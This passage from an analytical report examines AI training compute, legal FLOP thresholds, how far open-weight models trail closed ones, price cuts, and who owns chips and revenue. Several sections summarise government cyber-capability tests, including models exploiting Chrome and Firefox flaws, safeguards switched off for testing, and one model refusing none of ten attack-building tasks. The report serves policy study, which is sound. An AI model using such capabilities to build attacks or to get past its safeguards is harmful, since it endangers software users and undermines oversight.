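The performance effect matters most when a model's value depends on beating someone else's. In share trading, for example, a tiny advantage in speed can be worth a great deal. In the example where both sides grow sixfold a year, the follower's model has 216 times as much compute after three years, but its position relative to its rival has not improved. A leader may keep its customers even after losing its technical advantage if it has built its model into products that are inconvenient to leave.

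Cybersecurity involves both effects. An attacker needs only a good enough model to exploit a particular flaw in a program, and the access effect will eventually provide one. A defender with a better model can find the flaw first, but that helps only if the defender fixes it in time. Suppose leading models learn to find a certain kind of flaw 2.6 years before attackers can afford to. A company that updates its software every month should be safe, while a factory that replaces its control systems once a decade may not be. Rank matters too, because the defender has to keep up with an attacker whose models keep improving. A defender with a hundredth of the attacker's compute does not become safer just because its own model improves each year.

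In some fields, a better model may offer little defence. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. The danger then depends on the access effect, however far ahead the leader is. Specialised biological models may also need little compute. The protein model AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. For dangers of this kind, defenders can use the delay before others gain access to prepare other measures, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

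### Legal thresholds set in operations

Some AI laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. EU law sets its line at 10²⁵ FLOP and California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining frontier model*. Under the EU's guidelines, a developer can calculate the figure from its hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

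Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. At 40%, an H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 10²⁵ FLOP takes around 7 million chip-hours and costs $14 million at $2 an hour. This result is imprecise because it depends on the assumed utilisation. *Thomson* (2026), which applies the method to a family of language models, uses utilisation estimates of 35% to 85% for different stages of training. At 85%, the same chip-hours would provide 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

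A fixed line gradually stops catching the abilities it was meant to catch. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. To keep covering every model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, a law would have to lower its line as follows:

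| Yearly fall in compute needed | Line after 1 year (FLOP) | Line after 3 years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

McCandlish argues that a compute threshold of 10²⁶ alone already misses some capable models. According to IT之家, he also says that relying on it left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ would offset 2.1 years of efficiency gains at 3-fold a year, or 1.3 years at 6-fold. After that, legislators would have to lower it again.

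*Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports the investor David Sacks's objection that a draft bill with a 10²⁵ threshold would eventually cover much smaller companies too. He is probably right about the direction, since the $14 million run will cost about $2 million in five years if chips keep improving at Epoch AI's average rate. Whether that is a flaw depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to regulate the frontier, which is defined by who is ahead, the threshold should rise as the leaders' training runs grow. If it is meant to prevent a particular danger, such as help with building a biological weapon, the threshold should fall, because a start-up's model is as dangerous as a large company's model of the same ability. A single threshold cannot serve both purposes. McCandlish describes Anthropic's proposal as one for large developers,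 which would spare most start-ups but also exempt a small company that trained a dangerous model.

Repeatedly lowering the compute threshold works only up to a point. *The Closing Window* warns that compute rules would become unworkable if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Such a GPU might perform about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year, some 30,000 times less than 10²⁶. If 10²⁶ FLOP were enough to train a dangerous model today, one GPU would be enough in 9.4 years if the compute needed fell 3-fold a year, 5.8 years at 6-fold and 2.5 years at 60-fold. These estimates are probably too short, because many methods save less compute at small scale and a small model can't store as many facts. But the rules could fail well before then, once a dangerous model could be trained on a group of chips small enough to escape notice.

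backslashN worries that this point is close. One proposal for an international agreement would let developers publish their methods, on the grounds that governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP still takes around 10,000 H100s for most of a year, which would be hard to hide. At sixfold yearly gains, 1,000 would be enough after 1.3 years.

Rules based on capability would not require repeated changes to a compute threshold. They would apply to any model that could, for example, break into well-defended computer systems without help. Compute is a poor substitute for such a test. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads the Intelligence Index, but the seven models with the highest estimates of training compute all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, according to Our World in Data. Many of the newest models have no compute estimate, so the compute ranking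 could change.

Nobody can test a model before it exists, and a dangerous ability may go unnoticed until long after release. Developers do know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts. Loss is a possible compromise, since developers can forecast it and it reflects better methods as well as more compute. Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not to pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Limits based on loss alone would miss gains from reinforcement learning.

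A law could instead use a low compute threshold only to decide which models must be tested, and let the results determine what else the developer has to do. If legislators set the threshold low enough at first, an outdated one would mostly make some companies run unnecessary tests. The tests would also need to be replaced regularly.

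## Evidence on whether capability is spreading or concentrating

Developers of open-weight models now take roughly four to eight months to match the best closed models, whose owners sell access but keep the parameters private. Meanwhile, the five largest owners of AI chips have increased their share of the world's AI computing power to more than two thirds. Users get a wider choice of capable models and lower prices every few months, but very few organisations can afford to build the best models.

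### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI compares models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 it found that the best open-weight models were on average three months, or about 7 points, behind the best models of any kind. In May 2026 it estimated the lag at four months, or 8 points, which it described in its 1 June newsletter as a slight widening. This change is smaller than those caused by revisions to the index, since the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 was about 7 points in October but is less than 3 points in the May data.

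Four months may also understate the lag. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI finds that the best score rises by 14 points a year, and at that pace an 8-point gain takes about seven months. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0), released the previous August, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released in November. It was therefore five to eight months behind.

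The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, also finds a longer lag. Its capability scale works much like the one in Zhu's price index. With θ for a model's capability and δ for a task's difficulty, the chance of success is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI (2026) used 16 benchmarks and 35 models to place DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5. On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June. It matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older, overall. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which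 was four months older.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that leading open-weight models' lag behind the frontier narrowed from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026. The comparison covers only cybersecurity, using 70 short tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later estimates, both at the long end of the 4–7 month range.

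| Evaluator and date | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Best available | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, 2025 | Cybersecurity | Releases from January to September | 6–10 months |
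| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly, from photographs | Best available | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

These figures don't show a steady decline. Epoch AI's general estimate rose, CAISI's fell between two models released about two months apart, and the improvement AISI found in cybersecurity may not have lasted. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

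The gap in ability can also be large even when the lag is short. In June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index after 3.4 months, with a score of 51. Claude Fable 5, released a week before GLM-5.2, had already scored 60.

### Scores on public and private tests

Open-weight models may look better than they are because their developers can tune them to well-known benchmarks. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, placed it six months further behind. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show where the differences are.

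| Benchmark | Public? | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Yes | 75.3% | 81.0% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | Yes | 39.3% | 70.5% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 41.7% | 78.0% |

The two software tests are the strongest evidence for the objection. GLM-5.2 trails by 6 points on the public one and by 36 on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language. But the gap is almost as wide on CTF-Archive, which is public, so some of the difference must come from the kind of task or from the years developers have spent on the older tests. The gap on GPQA Diamond can't be large because both models get nearly everything right, although GLM-5.2 still makes almost twice as many mistakes.

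Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, shows a similar contrast. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and K3 beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), the two governments' testers gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It still completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, a task the testers estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours.

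*How far behind are open models?* finds that, across 17 benchmarks, open models trail by 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. AISI warns that its own tests may slightly overstate the lag, because it didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open models. The evidence suggests that public benchmarks understate the lag by a few months. For difficult, unfamiliar work, six to ten months is a better estimate than three or four.

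### Running last year's capability

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models an individual could run at home, on a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500, were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. It compared them with leading models on the Intelligence Index, user ratings and two sets of exam questions. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on the index in December 2024, and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with about 31 billion parameters scored 53 less than eight months later.

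Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any frontier capability will likely be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. That is probably too strong. Epoch AI notes that small models are more likely to have been tuned for particular benchmarks, and they can't store as many facts. The estimate also predates much of the shift to long agent sessions. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 31 billion parameters fills about half of a top gaming card's 32 gigabytes of memory, and the agent's working history has to fit in the rest.

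The best open-weight models need much more hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Even at 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 H100 chips. Renting those chips at $2 an hour each costs about $315,000 a year. A university or a medium-sized company could pay that, but few individuals could, and serving many users would take more chips.

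People who need only a little work done can rent such a system briefly or pay a company that hosts the model. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to develop attacks on Firefox from security fixes that its developers had published but not yet sent to users. A published fix reveals where the flaw is, and the model turned fixes for six releases into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was more than half a year behind the frontier in cybersecurity, but it was good enough to exploit flaws before users could install the update.

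### The price cuts of summer 2026

Using a model through its owner's paid service has become much cheaper too. On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and the price of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*, OpenAI says Luna matches the performance of the leading models of a year earlier and does a task that cost $1 with them for about 6 cents. That is a 17-fold fall in a year, slightly faster than the 13-fold yearly average in Epoch AI's data.

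Anthropic had planned to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5 in September, from $2 to $3 per million input tokens and from $10 to $15 per million output tokens. On 10 August, it made the lower prices permanent. The reduction from the previous model, Sonnet 4.6, is smaller than the token prices suggest because, as Willison points out, Sonnet 5 divides the same text into about 30% more tokens. Text that cost $3 to process with Sonnet 4.6 now costs $2.60, and would have cost $3.90 with the planned increase.

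Google launched Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July at $1.50 per million input tokens and cut the price to 75 cents within weeks, as PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports. Its successor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, costs the same, but both prices are due to double on 1 January. OpenAI kept its best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at $5 while Luna's price fell, so Sol went from costing five times as much per input token as Luna to 25 times as much.

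Chinese competition probably contributed to the price cuts. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) finds that Chinese developers charge far less than their foreign competitors and that users have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Moonshot announced K3 two weeks before OpenAI's cuts, and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models. OpenAI credits greater efficiency. Both explanations can be true, because efficiency lets a seller afford lower prices and competition gives it a reason to offer them. Prices fell mainly for cheap and mid-range models, where open-weight rivals are strongest, as we would expect if those rivals contributed to the cuts. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also compete with one another in that range, and the timing doesn't show which rivals mattered most.

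Tabarrok argues that open models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, because those companies make each existing level of ability cheaper as well as building smarter models. An open model's price advantage therefore depends on which of their models it is compared with. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents, a 45-fold difference. But Opus 4.5 was an expensive flagship when it came out. V4 Pro's advantage mostly disappeared when CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability. Across seven benchmarks, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

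Luna's price cut made American models even more competitive. In the spring, CAISI recorded V4 Pro's prices as $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens. Luna now costs 20 cents and $1.20, and judging by OpenAI's description, it is about as capable as V4 Pro. DeepSeek seems to have responded or found savings of its own, because AISI's estimate of $1.19 for 100 million tokens is lower than V4 Pro's spring prices would allow, even if every token came from the cache.

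A leading company's better models can also help it cut costs. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI used Sol to find computations that it could do in advance, skip or run in parallel when serving its models. If this kind of work saves a lot of money, a lead in capability will also help a company keep its costs below its competitors'.

Tabarrok's argument is about which companies win customers. It doesn't apply to people who want to run a model privately, alter it or use it without supervision, since a cheap model from OpenAI doesn't let them do any of those things. Open models also limit what the leading companies can charge, even when few people buy them. If OpenAI raised Luna's price tenfold, many customers could switch to open ones.

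### Who owns the chips and who earns the money

Serving models to millions of people is a much more concentrated business than running a model. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google alone holds around a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022. About three quarters of that is in chips Google designed.

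Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits chips to the cloud companies that rent them out rather than to the customers that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own almost none of the computing power they use. Anyone with money can rent from the same cloud companies, although the largest customers have reserved much of the supply. The figures also omit smuggled chips. Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter of 8 October, reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips entering China through Malaysia in a little over a year, which is too little to change the global shares much.

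Models that need fewer chips partly offset the concentration of chips. According to the same newsletter, the AI chips shipped between 2025 and 2027 could run 30–60 million agents at once with Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company that didn't need Fable 5's greater capability could therefore run the same number of agents on V4 Pro with 2–3% as many chips.

Revenue is highly concentrated too. Ho and Wu, whose study Stewart summarises, estimate annualised AI revenue of $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Six leading Chinese developers together earn about $11 billion, roughly a tenth of the two American companies' combined revenue. Some of that $11 billion comes from closed models, so the Chinese developers earn less than that from open ones.

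Open models probably have a much larger share of use than of revenue, because they cost less. If they handled half of all tokens at a tenth of the price of closed models, they would receive about 9% of the spending. These figures also omit some revenue earned by companies that host other developers' open models, and tokens that people generate on their own hardware don't appear in any seller's records. Download counts are a poor substitute for usage data. Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025, but CAISI found that in its first month people downloaded it less than 5% as often as they had OpenAI's weaker open-weight model, gpt-oss.

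Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, suggests that the money stays with the leaders because the best closed models can do more valuable tasks by the time an open model can do a given task and its cost drops. If so, open models could handle a growing share of the world's AI work without gaining much of the revenue.

### Paying for a frontier model

The years of experiments that lead up to a training run are a larger financial obstacle than the run itself. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, which hundreds of companies and most governments could afford. At the same rates, GPT-6 Astra's training run would cost about $1.3 billion even on the highest estimate of its size, 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers had for research, training and serving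 at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Renting even SpaceXAI's share would cost about $11 billion a year at $2 an hour. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Besides these five developers, Amazon and Microsoft could clearly pay for a similar effort. So could a few governments, and perhaps the largest Chinese technology companies if they could buy enough chips. That makes about ten organisations in the world, though this is a guess based on budgets.

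Staying half a year behind is much cheaper than leading. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $8 million on the same assumptions. Its more speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is 11 times as high. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a follower would need 1.3 years to close an 11-fold gap, but K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 on the Capabilities Index in less than six months. Moonshot may have better methods than outsiders assume, may have tuned K2.5 to the benchmarks, or may have learned from other companies' models through distillation. If distillation was the main reason, the low cost of following depends on other companies paying to develop the leading models.

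### Access that the owner controls

A paid service lets many people use a capability that only a few control. OpenAI has around a billion users, none of whom need to own a chip. But the company sets the price, monitors use, blocks some requests and can withdraw the model. AISI points out that downloading a model's parameters shifts control to users, because the developer can't change or withdraw the downloaded copies and users can often remove the safeguards.

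In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. On 9 June it put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. According to Anthropic, these safeguards block a much wider range of cybersecurity tasks than Sonnet 5's do. The public therefore got most of Mythos Preview's abilities after about two months, but not the hacking abilities that had led Anthropic to restrict it.

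The restriction kept only part of that hacking ability exclusive. CAISI tested several models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off. Mythos Preview scored 57 at turning known flaws into working attacks, compared with 41 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for GLM-5.2. But GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public the same month, did slightly better than Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles. Holding back a model does little to delay the spread of its abilities if a competitor sells a similar one without effective safeguards. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse any of the ten attack-building tasks CAISI used to test its safeguards.

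Governments can also cut off access. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 5*, Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. At the end of June, only a small group of approved customers had regained access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned to general sale, but a business that had built a product on it in early June would have had to switch to another model within weeks. A business running GLM-5.2 on its own chips would not have faced that risk.

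All the lags in this section start from the date a closed model became known to outsiders, so they leave out any time its developer spent using it privately before then. Epoch AI's data include AI co-mathematician, a Google DeepMind system for mathematical research, which is marked as unreleased and has no score. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it six months after the release, the developer has had the capability for nine months before anyone else can run it independently.
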